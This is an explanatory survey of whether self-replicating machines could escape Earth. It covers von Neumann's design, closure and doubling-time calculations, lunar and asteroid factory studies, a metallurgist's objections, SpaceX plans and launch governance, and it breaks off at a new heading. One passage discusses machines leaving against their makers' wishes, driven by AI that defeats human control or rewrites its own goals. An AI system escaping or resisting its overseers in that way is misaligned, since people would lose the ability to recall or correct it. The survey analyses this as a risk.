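# Self-replicating machines leaving Earth: the risk and its governance

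## Self-replicating machines and the idea that they could leave Earth

A self-replicating machine can build working copies of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s, and engineers have since proposed using them to build industry on the Moon and explore other stars. This could be cheaper than sending every machine from Earth, because the sender would pay to deliver only the first one, and it would make the rest using local rock and sunlight. But machines that need nothing more from their makers could be hard to control, because the makers would have little to withhold if they wanted the machines to stop.

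If self-replicating machines left Earth and kept multiplying, people might never get them back. The literature on that possibility is small and mostly speculative, a mixture of theory, design studies and argument. Nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw material.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Animals and plants can reproduce without their offspring becoming simpler. It is harder to see how machines could do the same, because a machine tool is more complicated than the objects it makes, so each generation of machines built by machines should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could avoid this loss. The historical survey *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he had a general design by 1948.

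The machine has three working components and a stored description of them. The constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives, using parts from its surroundings. The copier, B, duplicates descriptions without acting on them. The controller, C, switches A and B on in turn. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, write the stored description as f(A + B + C). It is easiest to picture as a punched tape.

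The cycle starts with one machine and one tape. C switches on B, which makes a second tape. C then switches on A, which reads a tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, C attaches the spare tape to the new machine and releases them. There are now two copies of (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), and each can repeat the cycle.

The important step is using the tape twice. A reads it as instructions, and B copies it mark by mark without interpreting it. Von Neumann's tape therefore needs to describe only the machinery. If it had to describe everything in the finished product, it would have to describe itself, including that description, without end. Without B, the first offspring would have no tape to read and could not reproduce. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, state formally that a machine that builds itself from instructions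 has not replicated until something also copies the instructions.

Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle report a comparison in which ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) correspond to the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase to the copier, and the molecules that switch genes on and off to the controller. DNA is the tape, which the cell both reads and copies. The match is incomplete, because cells contain much that the scheme lacks.

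Two further features matter for safety. First, von Neumann noticed that the tape could also describe an additional machine, D, which the replicator would build along with each copy of itself. D could be anything the constructor can build, such as a solar panel or a weapon, which is why the scheme interests industry. Second, changes to the tape can be inherited. A random change to the part that describes A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile. If the change is in the description of D, the offspring still copies itself, but it builds something slightly different and passes the difference on. Von Neumann welcomed such copying errors, which are differences between copy and original that the design did not intend. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he hoped that lines of machines would evolve to perform harder tasks.

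All this is a result in logic, and it leaves out most of the engineering. Von Neumann's machine floats in an unlimited stock of ready-made parts. He set aside fuel and energy, and the machine cannot repair itself. The one version he designed in detail is on an abstract grid, where one machine and its tape would fill roughly 200,000 squares. A simplified version first ran on a computer in 1995.

### Replicators, closure and doubling time

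A replicator is a physical machine, or a group of machines, that can build working copies of itself. For example, a lunar mine, smelter and workshop would count as one replicator if together they could build a second mine, smelter and workshop.

Self-copying programs differ from self-replicating machines because they cannot build the hardware they run on. The Internet worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988 spread widely and did real damage, but every copy ran on a computer that people had already built. Self-copying software might one day spread among the controllers of self-replicating machines, but it cannot move physical material by itself.

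A bacterium does move matter, taking in simple nutrients and making all its own working parts. Engineers would like a replicator to do the same, but the bacterium evolved without anyone specifying its design. Machines built so far are far less capable. Hein and Baxter cite the robots of Zykov and colleagues, which assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated parts. Those robots are replicators in the sense that one produces another, but they depend entirely on someone to supply the parts.

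Closure is the share of a replicator's parts, by mass, that it can make from local materials. Full closure is 100 per cent. The replicator must import any parts it cannot make, typically computer chips. The survey *More Recent Developments* traces discussion of this problem back to the computer scientist Michael Arbib, who in the 1960s called it the fixed point problem of components. The machines that make the parts also consist of parts, which something in the system has to make. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse asked how elaborate the surroundings must be for a given machine to reproduce. He considered a replicator more autonomous the less it needed from its surroundings.

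A high closure figure can be misleading because the parts that are hardest to make are often the lightest. A 100-tonne replicator with 99 per cent closure by mass must import one tonne of parts, such as computer chips, for each copy, so a thousand copies need a thousand tonnes. Whoever supplies those parts can stop the growth by withholding them. The last percentage point of closure matters more to safety than the ninety before it, because a fully closed replicator needs no imports and can no longer be stopped this way.

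The doubling time is the time a population of replicators takes to double. The seed is the first set of machines delivered to a site, from which all later copies descend. With a doubling time of one year, a seed of one machine becomes about a thousand machines in ten years and about a million in twenty, if every machine keeps copying itself, none breaks down and the material lasts. No real population meets these conditions for long, but the calculation shows why growth looks harmless in the early years, when there are still few machines.

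### From theory to space factories and probes

The idea of a spacecraft that reproduces is older than von Neumann's scheme. *More Recent Developments* credits it to the physicist J. D. Bernal, in 1929. In 1974, Arbib suggested that a civilisation could signal to others with machines that reproduce each time they travel a fixed distance. The machines would spread from the home planet in a sphere without thinning out, whereas a radio signal weakens with distance.

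Larger projects followed. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson described replicators that would transform deserts on Earth and make other planets habitable. He remarked that, once the first machine was running, it seemed oddly like getting something for nothing. A 1980 NASA study explored a lunar factory that would enlarge itself. The same year, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler used the name "von Neumann probe" for a self-replicating spacecraft that sends its copies on to new places. He used the concept to argue that intelligent aliens do not exist.

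The proposals raised fears of losing control of the machines, including among the members of the NASA team. This fear is popularly called "grey goo", a term from the debate over molecular nanotechnology that Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* opened in 1986. It originally described tiny replicators turning everything on Earth into more replicators, but is now used for runaway machines of any size. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, uses it for a population explosion among the lunar machines whose components he is trying to 3D-print. He regards interstellar probes as a natural extension of the lunar work, although Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued in 1983 that no intelligent species would be so irresponsible as to release such machines into the Galaxy. Ellery thinks the public fear is "magnified out of all proportion", but he also thinks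 the machines are too useful for anyone to renounce, so somebody has to solve the control problem.

Self-replicating machines became part of company plans in 2026. Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, "will be the first Von Neumann machine". Teslarati reported his posts, and The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026) dates them to February. The Space Review quotes him on a "self-growing city on the Moon", which he thinks is possible in under ten years. These claims are predictions, and he made them without a demonstration.

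SpaceX has put a more concrete and more modest plan before investors. *Pure insanity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's filings describe lunar factories that would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from the Moon's surface layer and turn them into satellites for AI computing. An electromagnetic launcher would launch the satellites from the Moon without rockets. Chips and some other materials would still come from Earth. Jaret Matthews, who runs the rover company Astrolab, told Gerut that such factories would be fully robotic and would arrive in pieces for assembly on the surface. As described, the factories would make satellites rather than more factories, so the plan does not yet include a replicator. It does include most of the surrounding equipment, and it combines local bulk material with imported electronics, as any early replicator probably would. Ryan Westerdahl, a former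 SpaceX engineer, said that Musk is usually "off by a few years" in his dates.

### What would count as a mass escape

Mass escape is the departure from Earth of enough replicators that they can keep multiplying and people can no longer recall or destroy them all. Despite the name, a single machine would be enough if it had full closure and was out of reach. Even ten thousand machines would not qualify if every copy needed a chip from Earth, because they would stop multiplying when deliveries ended.

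This could happen in three ways. In the first, a company or space agency lawfully and publicly lands an industrial replicator on the Moon or an asteroid, and the machines might then keep copying themselves past the planned number because a limit failed or because stopping them would have cost too much. The launch would not look like an escape. The point of no return would come years later and far from Earth, perhaps without anyone noticing.

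Someone might also release replicators on purpose. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross has imagined an alien civilisation that sends out a single von Neumann probe programmed to multiply, build lasers and fire on any planet that shows signs of technology. The forum essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) applies this scenario to human settlers around many stars, any one group of whom could do the same. Good engineering would not prevent this, because a designer who wants unlimited growth would leave out the limits.

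In the remaining version, the machines leave against their makers' wishes. This requires the most capable technology, because the machines would have to obtain a launch or build a launcher while people tried to stop them. The forum post *Grey Goo Requires AI* argues that replicators would need a powerful artificial intelligence inside them to defeat human control and to manage the logistics of building themselves in many different environments. The argument is strongest for Earth, where people are nearby and can cut the power. It is weaker for machines already working on an asteroid, where there may be nobody to overcome, although the logistics are no easier there. Hein and Baxter write that an advanced probe might need software that can rewrite itself, including its own goals, to adapt to an unknown star system. They list as an open question how anyone could then be sure that the probe would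 do no harm.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that mass escape is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, rests on six premises:

1. Replicators can copy themselves from materials in space.
2. They can leave Earth.
3. They spread faster than anyone can stop them.
4. The limits on their replication fail, or nobody builds limits in.
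5. Institutions do not prevent it.
6. The loss that follows is vast and permanent.

The conclusion requires all six premises, but which one is hardest to satisfy differs among the three kinds of escape. For the industrial replicator, the second premise is almost trivially true because its owners pay for the launch, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the fourth. In a deliberate release, the fourth premise is true by design, and the conclusion depends mainly on the fifth. For machines that leave against their makers' wishes, the main difficulty is leaving Earth.

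The premises also affect one another. A machine that can use the materials it finds in unfamiliar terrain needs flexibility, and the NASA team of 1980 suspected that this would have to include some ability to reprogram itself. If so, the engineering that makes the first premise true also makes the fourth more likely. But if closure is only partial and chips still come from Earth, the first premise holds only in part, and the third is much harder to defend because stopping deliveries would also stop growth.

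The sixth premise needs its own argument. Covering the Moon in idle mining machines would be expensive and shameful, but humanity would survive it. Runaway growth would lead to existential loss only with some further harm, such as machines attacking people or consuming the resources on which a long future in space would depend.

Most writers address only one or two of these premises. Freitas and Merkle focus on how a machine could copy itself, and Ellery's 2022 paper focuses on how to cap the number of copies. The essay *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* proposes a field of law for risks that involve more than one celestial body, while Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, examines how AI strains the treaty on liability for damage by space objects. JordanStone comes closest to combining the premises, with an argument that covers spread, failed governance and permanent loss. He gives, as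 best guesses, a 100 per cent chance that self-replicating machines are physically possible and a 75 per cent chance that they would end a galactic civilisation if released. However, his argument begins after people have settled other stars, when copying in space and departure from Earth are no longer in question.

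## Can a machine copy itself from materials found in space?

JordanStone's figure of 100 per cent refers to whether self-replication is physically possible, and bacteria show that it is. It is much less certain that engineers could build a machine that copies itself from lunar soil or asteroid rock. The evidence is four design programmes, some laboratory hardware and an unresolved argument about metallurgy.

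### From ready-made parts to raw rock

Most later designs start from NASA's 1980 study. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the study's proposal for an automated factory on the Moon that would make useful goods and build more factories. People on Earth would control it and could improve the design from one generation to the next.

The team planned to develop the factory in four phases, which are still a good measure of progress. In Phase A, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, load its own program into the copy and switch it on. The copy would then have to build another robot, to show that it had inherited the ability. In Phase B, the robot would also make other products. In Phase C, people would supply only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, so the system would have to make every part it needed, including the parts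 of its own part-making machines. In Phase D, the system would start from natural rock and soil.

Existing machines are still close to Phase A. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) reviewed existing self-replicating hardware and found only systems that join prefabricated parts. The 3D printer RepRap goes a little further in one respect, since it can print many of its own plastic parts.

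Phase D is harder than digging and melting because modern industry uses 84 chemical elements, some of which are very rare in lunar soil. The NASA team estimated that a factory equipped to extract all 84 would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, since it would have to process a vast quantity of soil to collect enough of the rarest ones. A practical replicator must therefore use only common elements. This is easy enough for a steel beam, but many electronic components use scarce elements such as gallium and indium.

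The team also explained that proving full closure would require listing every screw, washer and spring in the factory and showing that the factory could make each one. The team argued only that closure was plausible, which is much weaker than such a proof.

### How much to send

The NASA seed would weigh 100 tonnes and contain mining and paving robots, a chemical plant to extract materials from soil, workshops to turn them into parts, and robots to assemble the parts. The factory would grow outwards from the landing site in a circle. The metallurgist Peter Marinko puts the study's assumed closure at roughly 90 to 96 per cent (*A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, 2026).

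Delivering a seed of this size is expensive, because each kilogram on the Moon requires about four kilograms in low Earth orbit. At the older launch price of $10,000 per kilogram, the launches to orbit alone would cost $4 billion. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) make this calculation and propose a much lighter seed. It could not copy itself at first, and the ability would develop over six generations of machines.

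The first generation would be about 7.7 tonnes of modern equipment from Earth, including five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three remotely controlled humanoid robots. These machines would build a second generation from alloys extracted from lunar soil. The alloys would be poor, so the new machines would be about 2.5 times as heavy as the originals and less efficient.

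After this setback, each generation would improve on the one before. The machines would begin to make plastics and rubber from carbon in polar ice, then circuit boards, and then the lithography machines that print computer chips. Chips would come from Earth until the fifth generation and from the Moon afterwards. By the sixth generation, the industry would make everything it needed. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and catching up with the present in a few decades, with the advantage that people on Earth already know how to do it.

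In their main model, each generation takes two years. If the factories work at full speed, people must land a total of 41 tonnes on the Moon, and the programme ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half speed, 12 tonnes are enough, but the programme ends with only 156 tonnes and 60 robots. In November 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, roughly estimated in issue 480 of his newsletter *Import AI* that SpaceX's Starship rocket could land the 12 to 41 tonnes for $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices (Clark, 2026).

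Delivery therefore looks affordable for a large company or a space agency, but it is only part of the cost. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and they leave out the cost of developing the machines and paying their operators. Their results also depend heavily on their assumptions. The commercial printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, at which speed a generation could take ten years. If solar power were available 40 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent, the industry would end up less than a tenth as large. If the robots were three times slower, the mass that had to be landed would rise to about 83 tonnes. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) adds that having people at a lunar outpost while the industry develops would be highly desirable, at a cost of about 22 per cent of the civil space budgets of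 the countries behind the International Space Station.

Metzger and colleagues avoid the term "self-replicator" because their machines would never form a compact set that builds a copy of itself nearby. They picture an economy of specialised sites, in which one laboratory might make the chips for the whole Moon. Such a network would still be a replicator if it could build a second network elsewhere. Until it built another chip laboratory, it would be easier to stop than a field of identical factories, because shutting down the one laboratory would cut off the chips. The plan also includes a fleet of six spacecraft to carry 72 tonnes of equipment and robots to the asteroid belt and start a second industry there.

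Borgue and Hein avoid the need to make chips in space by having their probe carry them from Earth. The probe has a mass of about 70 kilograms and works on asteroids, where it does not have to land and take off against strong gravity. A robotic arm collects material, a small printer forms parts from metal powder and an organic binder, and the arm assembles them. The probe makes 47 kilograms of each copy, mostly structural and mechanical parts. The other 23 kilograms, including the computers, sensors, radios and solar cells, come from Earth in a storage compartment. Borgue and Hein round the closure to 70 per cent.

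Each copy saves only about 2 kilograms of launch mass, because an ordinary probe without the mining and printing equipment would have a mass of just 25 kilograms. These savings must offset the extra equipment on the first probe. Borgue and Hein estimate that the scheme would become cheaper than ordinary probes after about 17 copies. At 75 per cent closure it would take only 7, because a small reduction in imported mass greatly increases the saving. They leave out development costs, which might cancel the advantage, and do not estimate how long it would take to make a copy.

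Borgue and Hein thought in 2020 that such a probe could launch within ten years. It could not copy itself indefinitely, because it would stop when the compartment was empty. It would also be confined to the Solar System, because it runs on sunlight and asteroids contain too little uranium and thorium to power it instead.

### Motors that exist and electronics that do not

Alex Ellery's group at Carleton University in Canada has done the most extensive laboratory work among these programmes. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) treats a robot as essentially an arrangement of electric motors and a computer as an arrangement of electronic switches. If a 3D printer could make motors and switches from local material, it could in principle make the excavators, the processing machines and another printer.

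By 2022 the group had built several parts of this system. They had made a prototype electric motor largely by 3D printing, although it still had wound wire coils and needed some assembly by hand. They had used a lens to melt aluminium alloy and deposited the metal directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and plastic in the same object. They had also combined an earlier motor with printed gears to make two jointed panels assemble themselves. They were still building a printer with separate heads for melting metal, extruding plastic and finishing surfaces.

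The electronics were only a proposal, and Ellery's group had not yet printed a vacuum tube. He wants to replace chips with these glass devices, which early computers used as switches, because tubes can be made from far fewer materials and under much less demanding conditions. They consist mainly of tungsten, nickel, glass and an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Tubes are bulky, so he would connect them as analogue neural networks, hoping to need fewer.

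Getting the raw materials from space was also a proposal. Ellery lists substances that would cover a replicator's main functions, from iron for structures to silicone oil for lubrication, and chemical reactions for extracting them from asteroid minerals. He says people could potentially make the printed motor from extraterrestrial resources. The group had not yet turned simulated or real asteroid rock into a finished motor in one continuous process.

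"Imminent" is therefore generous. The motor is useful evidence, because motors are among the more complicated mechanical parts and every robot needs them. But in Phase C the system must also make the printer that makes the motor, and in Phase D it must make the metal as well. Ellery suggests that a finished probe would copy itself within a few years, but this is an assumption about machines that have not been designed yet.

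Replacing chips with vacuum tubes could also leave a replicator without enough computing power for the AI it needs. Borgue and Hein argue that large self-replicating factories would need better AI than anyone had in 2020 to coordinate mining and manufacturing without people. AI has improved quickly since then, but it runs on advanced chips, the hardest parts for a replicator to make. Ellery expects his probes to plan, learn and interpret what they see. He had not shown that a vacuum-tube computer of reasonable size could do this.

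### The cost of the last few per cent

Even a small need for imports becomes enormous when the population keeps doubling. Suppose a 100-tonne seed with 96 per cent closure needs 4 tonnes of imported parts for each copy, and the population doubles every year. The machines add one copy in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The imports they need in year *n* are:

imports = *M* × (1 − *c*) × 2^(*n* − 1)

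Here *M* is the mass of one replicator and *c* is the closure, written as a fraction. In year 10 the machines add 512 copies and need 2,048 tonnes of parts. In year 20 they add 524,288 copies and need about 2.1 million tonnes.

Rockets would struggle to deliver this much even under very optimistic plans. As Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Musk told investors in August 2026 that Starship would one day launch more than a million tons a year to orbit, and probably ten million eventually. Each kilogram delivered to the Moon requires four kilograms in orbit, so the imports for year 20 would take more than eight million tons of launch capacity, and those for year 21 would take twice as much.

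When deliveries reach their limit, the population stops doubling every year and instead grows by the fixed number of copies that a year's deliveries can support. The table shows when this would happen if the supplier could land at most 1,000 tonnes a year on the Moon.

| Closure | Imports per copy | Imports needed in year 20 | First year that needs over 1,000 tonnes | Most copies per year from then on |
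|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 2.1 million tonnes | Year 9 | 250 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 524,000 tonnes | Year 11 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 52,000 tonnes | Year 15 | 10,000 |
| 100% | None | None | Never | No limit from imports |

Raising closure from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts imports to a tenth, but this allows only three or four more years of doubling. At full closure, imports no longer limit growth, which then depends on energy, raw material and how long the machines last.

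Chips and other electronics are the main reason that the last few per cent are so difficult. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent, of the 7.7-tonne first set of machines that Metzger and colleagues describe. A replicator that could make everything except its electronics would therefore have a closure of about 95 per cent, close to the figure in the example. Making the simpler electronic parts locally would help, but not enough to allow indefinite growth. When Metzger and colleagues modelled an industry that imported only its chips, the mass of imports still grew exponentially. They expect that chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

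However, the low mass of chips makes them easy to stockpile. If a replicator needed only 10 kilograms of chips per copy, a single 100-tonne cargo would be enough for 10,000 copies. The machines would stop multiplying when the stock ran out, but until then the supplier could not slow them by withholding further shipments. Any assessment therefore has to consider the size of the stock on site as well as the closure figure.

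Runaway growth requires machines that make their own chips or work without them. A company on the Moon could keep importing chips because that was cheaper than building a chip factory there. A self-replicating starship could not import them, so *Space Development and Space Science Together* states that it would need 100 per cent closure, with no imported parts.

### A metallurgist's objections

Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, published his essay in July 2026 on Centauri Dreams, a website about deep-space exploration. He thinks discussions of von Neumann probes pass too quickly over how the probe would mine local material and build a copy. People usually assume the hard part is propulsion, navigation or AI. He raises four problems with the manufacturing and the machines' survival, and readers of the site replied to most of them.

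A machine building copies of itself from asteroid material would have to separate useful minerals from waste. On Earth, processing plants let heavy particles sink or use water to float the valuable ones to the surface. These methods need gravity and fluids, which are scarce on an asteroid. Magnets and electric fields could separate some of the material, but nobody has demonstrated this on an industrial scale in microgravity. Both also perform badly with fine dust that carries an electric charge and sticks together.

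Several readers pointed out that some asteroids already contain metallic iron and nickel, which a machine could collect with magnets. One suggested that a probe could spin its equipment to replace gravity. These ideas would help with iron and nickel more than with the rarer ingredients of electronics. The problem is less severe for a factory on the Moon, because the Moon has some gravity and has water ice near its poles.

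The next problem is turning ore into metal. This normally takes carbon or hydrogen to remove the oxygen, other materials to carry away impurities, and a furnace with a heat-resistant lining, which itself has to be made in a furnace. A replicator would have to start this cycle from raw soil and recycle nearly all its chemicals, since it could not replace them from air or water as a plant on Earth does. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through the whole cycle in a process flowsheet, which would specify each step and what passes between them.

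One reader replied that melting metal in space might not require a lining. Another recalled a chemist who had worked on the problem and thought people could solve it in a decade or two. Ellery had given a more detailed answer in a 2022 paper, four years before the essay. In one process, carbon monoxide reacts with nickel or iron to form a compound that later releases the pure metal. This works at 55 °C for nickel and 175 °C for iron, far below their melting points. Another process uses electricity to remove oxygen from solid metal oxides in a bath of molten salt at 900 to 1,000 °C.

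Both processes reduce the need for very hot furnaces but do not remove it. One of Ellery's routes to silicon runs at 1,600 °C. The iron reaction takes place at 100 times normal atmospheric pressure, so the replicator would have to make strong pressure vessels. It would also need a container that can withstand the molten salt. Ellery's list of reactions goes further than the block diagrams that Marinko complains about, but it is still far from a plant that runs without people.

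Marinko thinks closure figures understate the difficulty, because the missing few per cent are the hardest items to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. He gives the example of wire insulation. On Earth it is nearly always plastic made from oil, and oil exists because living things concentrated carbon over hundreds of millions of years. Glass, ceramics and mica also insulate, but they are heavy and brittle, and coating a thin wire with them requires quite different equipment.

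The replies are most convincing on insulation. Readers noted that some meteorites contain 3 to 5 per cent organic material, and that a chemical plant could make methane from carbon and water and continue from there with ordinary chemistry. Ellery had already proposed insulating with glass, ceramics and silicone plastic, and he describes how to make the silicone from silicon and gases while recycling the acid. Metzger and colleagues would make plastics from the carbon in lunar polar ice. None of these proposals is a working production line, but the ingredients are available and the chemistry is familiar.

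Nobody gave a comparable answer for chips. Marinko describes a modern chip factory as possibly the most complex thing people have ever built, with tens of thousands of specialised inputs. He doubts that anyone could shrink one to fit in a 500-kilogram probe or even the 100-tonne NASA seed. The most specific reply was that space already provides the vacuum chipmaking requires, so a factory there wouldn't need vacuum chambers, but the reader who made this point still regarded semiconductors as by far the biggest obstacle. Metzger and colleagues avoid shrinking the factory by letting the industry grow for several generations before it builds one, and they accept cruder chips than those made on Earth. This approach is more promising, but it depends on robots that can build lithography machines as easily as people do.

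Marinko considers ageing the hardest problem. An interstellar probe would have to work after a journey of tens of thousands of years, and the longest missions in deep space, the Voyagers, have lasted roughly 50. Over such a journey, radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, and thin metal whiskers grow and can cause short circuits. The repair equipment ages too. A reader suggested surrounding the probe with ice to protect it from radiation, but this would not prevent the changes in solder or the growth of whiskers. Ageing hardly affects a replicator on the Moon, which might only need to last a few years before its copies replaced it.

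These problems lead Marinko to a more general test. A replicator uses energy to turn rock into precision parts, and it can sustain itself only if it makes new parts faster than its existing ones wear out. A factory could therefore have full closure in theory and still fail because it works too slowly. The calculations behind the table above assume that no machine breaks down, so they leave this out.

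Marinko does not claim that self-replicating probes are impossible, and he says he would be glad for someone to prove him wrong with a flowsheet. One reader saw no difficulty in drawing flowsheets for iron, silicon and plastics, but none of the replies included one. Marinko's essay is an expert's judgement without calculations, so it cannot show that full closure is impossible. It does show that the published closure figures, which estimate which parts a factory could make, are weak evidence that the whole chain of processes would work together.

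### SpaceX's plans for lunar factories

Under its plans, SpaceX would test some of this equipment on the Moon. The satellite factories in the company's filings would need chips from Earth and an electromagnetic launcher (also called a mass driver). Musk repeated the factory plan to investors on 4 August 2026. Kovac reports that he described largely robotic factories and said they would arrive "faster than you think", though he admitted that they sounded like science fiction.

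Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon was not a ludicrous idea, since lower gravity would reduce the fuel needed to launch satellites. This argument supports making satellites on the Moon whether or not the factory can copy itself. Setting up the first factory would still be extremely expensive. SpaceX's space business lost $542 million in the quarter it had just reported.

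Neither the filings nor Kovac's account of the investor call includes any claim that the factories would copy themselves. Musk made his remarks about von Neumann machines separately.

The scale of Musk's ambitions, however, makes self-replication more attractive. He told investors that lunar manufacturing could allow people to launch computing power into space at 1,000 times the scale of Earth's economy, and perhaps a million times. SpaceX seems unlikely to approach this by delivering finished factories from Earth. It could more plausibly grow by using factories that made their own excavators, refineries and robots, and it would have a commercial reason to develop such factories even if it never intended to build a replicator.

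A lunar factory building satellites for AI computing would still have to import chips. These satellites consist largely of chips, so shipments from Earth would limit production however well the robots handled the metal. To remove this limit, a company would have to make chips on the Moon, and it would then have solved the hardest part of full closure for reasons unrelated to self-replication.

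## What it takes to leave Earth, and how launch systems are protected

Anyone who wanted replicators in space, even a company that could make chips on the Moon, would have to launch the first machines from Earth. Launches are expensive and closely supervised, which limits how a mass escape could begin. These limits matter much less once machines are in space, because leaving the Moon or an asteroid takes far less energy than leaving Earth.

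### Why Earth is hard to leave

A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant backwards, and early in the flight it must also lift the propellant it will burn later. The rocket equation gives the cost:

mass ratio = *e*^(*v* / *u*)

The mass ratio is the rocket's mass at lift-off divided by its mass once the propellant is gone. It equals *e*^(*v*/*u*), where *v* is the speed the rocket has to gain, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *e* is about 2.718. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 km/s, a reasonable figure for a chemical rocket, the mass ratio doubles for every additional 2.4 km/s the rocket has to gain.

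Escaping the Moon takes about 2.4 km/s, which is one doubling. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, or nearly four doublings. Orbital speed accounts for roughly 7.8 km/s of that, and the rest is needed to overcome gravity and air resistance.

| Journey | Speed needed | Mass ratio | Propellant as a share of starting mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface to low Earth orbit | 9.4 km/s | 14.7 | 93% |
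| Earth's surface to escape from Earth | 12.6 km/s | 36.6 | 97% |
| Moon's surface to escape from the Moon | 2.4 km/s | 2.0 | 50% |
| Surface of a one-kilometre asteroid to escape from it | 0.0005 km/s | 1.0001 | about 0.01% |

A rocket bound for Earth orbit therefore has only 7 per cent of its starting mass left for tanks, engines and payload together. If the tanks and engines took 6 per cent, the payload would be less than 1 per cent. Engineers increase the payload by building rockets in stages and dropping each stage when it is empty. If two stages each provided half the speed, and each stage's tanks and engines made up 6 per cent of the rocket's remaining mass when that stage ignites, the payload would rise to about 4 per cent of the starting mass.

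A rocket leaving the Moon has half its starting mass left after burning its propellant, so even a badly made single stage would be enough to escape. Metzger and colleagues expect the first machines made from lunar alloys to be about 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. Tanks and engines that heavy would cut the payload of the two-stage rocket on Earth from 4 per cent of its starting mass to about 1 per cent, but a single-stage lunar rocket built the same way could still carry about a third of its starting mass off the Moon. Because the Moon has no air, SpaceX can also plan to launch satellites from it with an electromagnetic launcher instead of a rocket. A spacecraft that only just escapes the Moon is still in orbit around Earth, but it needs relatively little extra speed to leave for the rest of the Solar System.

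The rocket equation makes it even harder for machines to leave Earth against their makers' wishes. Besides copying themselves, they would have to build a large, light and precisely made rocket and collect about 14 tonnes of propellant for every tonne of everything else, unless they could use someone else's rocket.

### Who can launch

Besides the rocket, an orbital launch needs a pad with equipment to store and load propellant, of which a SpaceX Falcon 9 carries about 500 tonnes. Technicians have to attach the payload to the rocket and test the connections. The range, which is the area around and beneath the flight path, must be clear of aircraft and ships, and the rocket needs radio frequencies for tracking and commands. All this takes trained staff, usually from several organisations. Launching within 48 hours of a request is still a goal, even for urgent military and civil missions. In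 *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), the White House ordered a study of the obstacles to it.

Few organisations can do all this. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* lists 25 providers that together attempted 325 orbital launches in 2025, 193 of them American. In Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell counts 329 attempts, 181 of them American. National totals depend on choices such as BryceTech's decision to treat Rocket Lab, which has a subsidiary in New Zealand, as a US company. McDowell's 2025 total was a record, and he had counted another 226 attempts by late September 2026.

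SpaceX made 170 of the 181 American attempts, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*. BryceTech estimates that it carried about 2,225 of the 2,712 tonnes of spacecraft launched worldwide, or 82 per cent. In China, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation has 93 per cent of the domestic launch market, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026). About 83 per cent of US launches leave from three federal sites, two next to each other in Florida and one in California, according to an FAA figure cited in the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues National Space Transportation Policy Targeting 1,000 Annual Launches*.

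Existing rockets could deliver a seed. Sending NASA's 100-tonne design to the Moon would require launching about 400 tonnes into low Earth orbit, or about 15 per cent of the spacecraft mass launched worldwide in 2025. Sending the 41 tonnes in the main model of Metzger and colleagues would require about 6 per cent of that year's mass. Launch capacity is therefore hardly an obstacle for a company that owns a fleet of rockets, though it is for an outsider without one.

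Capacity is also likely to grow, though official forecasts differ on how much. The White House wants US ranges to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. In July 2026, AVweb's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* reported an official forecast that government-authorised operations would rise from 214 that year to 507 by 2036. By October, the Department of Transportation expected 10,000 a year by 2035, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026). The second forecast is about twenty times the first, so neither is a good basis for planning.

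Governments can prevent unauthorised launches more easily because they have only a few launch companies and sites to watch. This helps less if the dominant company wants to launch a replicator itself. SpaceX has the largest launch fleet and the most developed plans for lunar factories, so it would not need another firm to carry its machines. The US government would still have to approve the launch, but it depends on SpaceX for its own access to space.

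Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that this dependence makes governments reluctant to regulate. They compare SpaceX with the East India Companies, which European states used to extend their power overseas and then struggled to control. A government that restrains its leading company risks falling behind a rival, so reform tends to come only after a crisis. The paper's market shares are measured, but its prediction about regulation rests on a historical analogy. Unlike the East India Companies, SpaceX governs no territory and has no army, and the US government can refuse it a licence.

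### Licences and payload reviews

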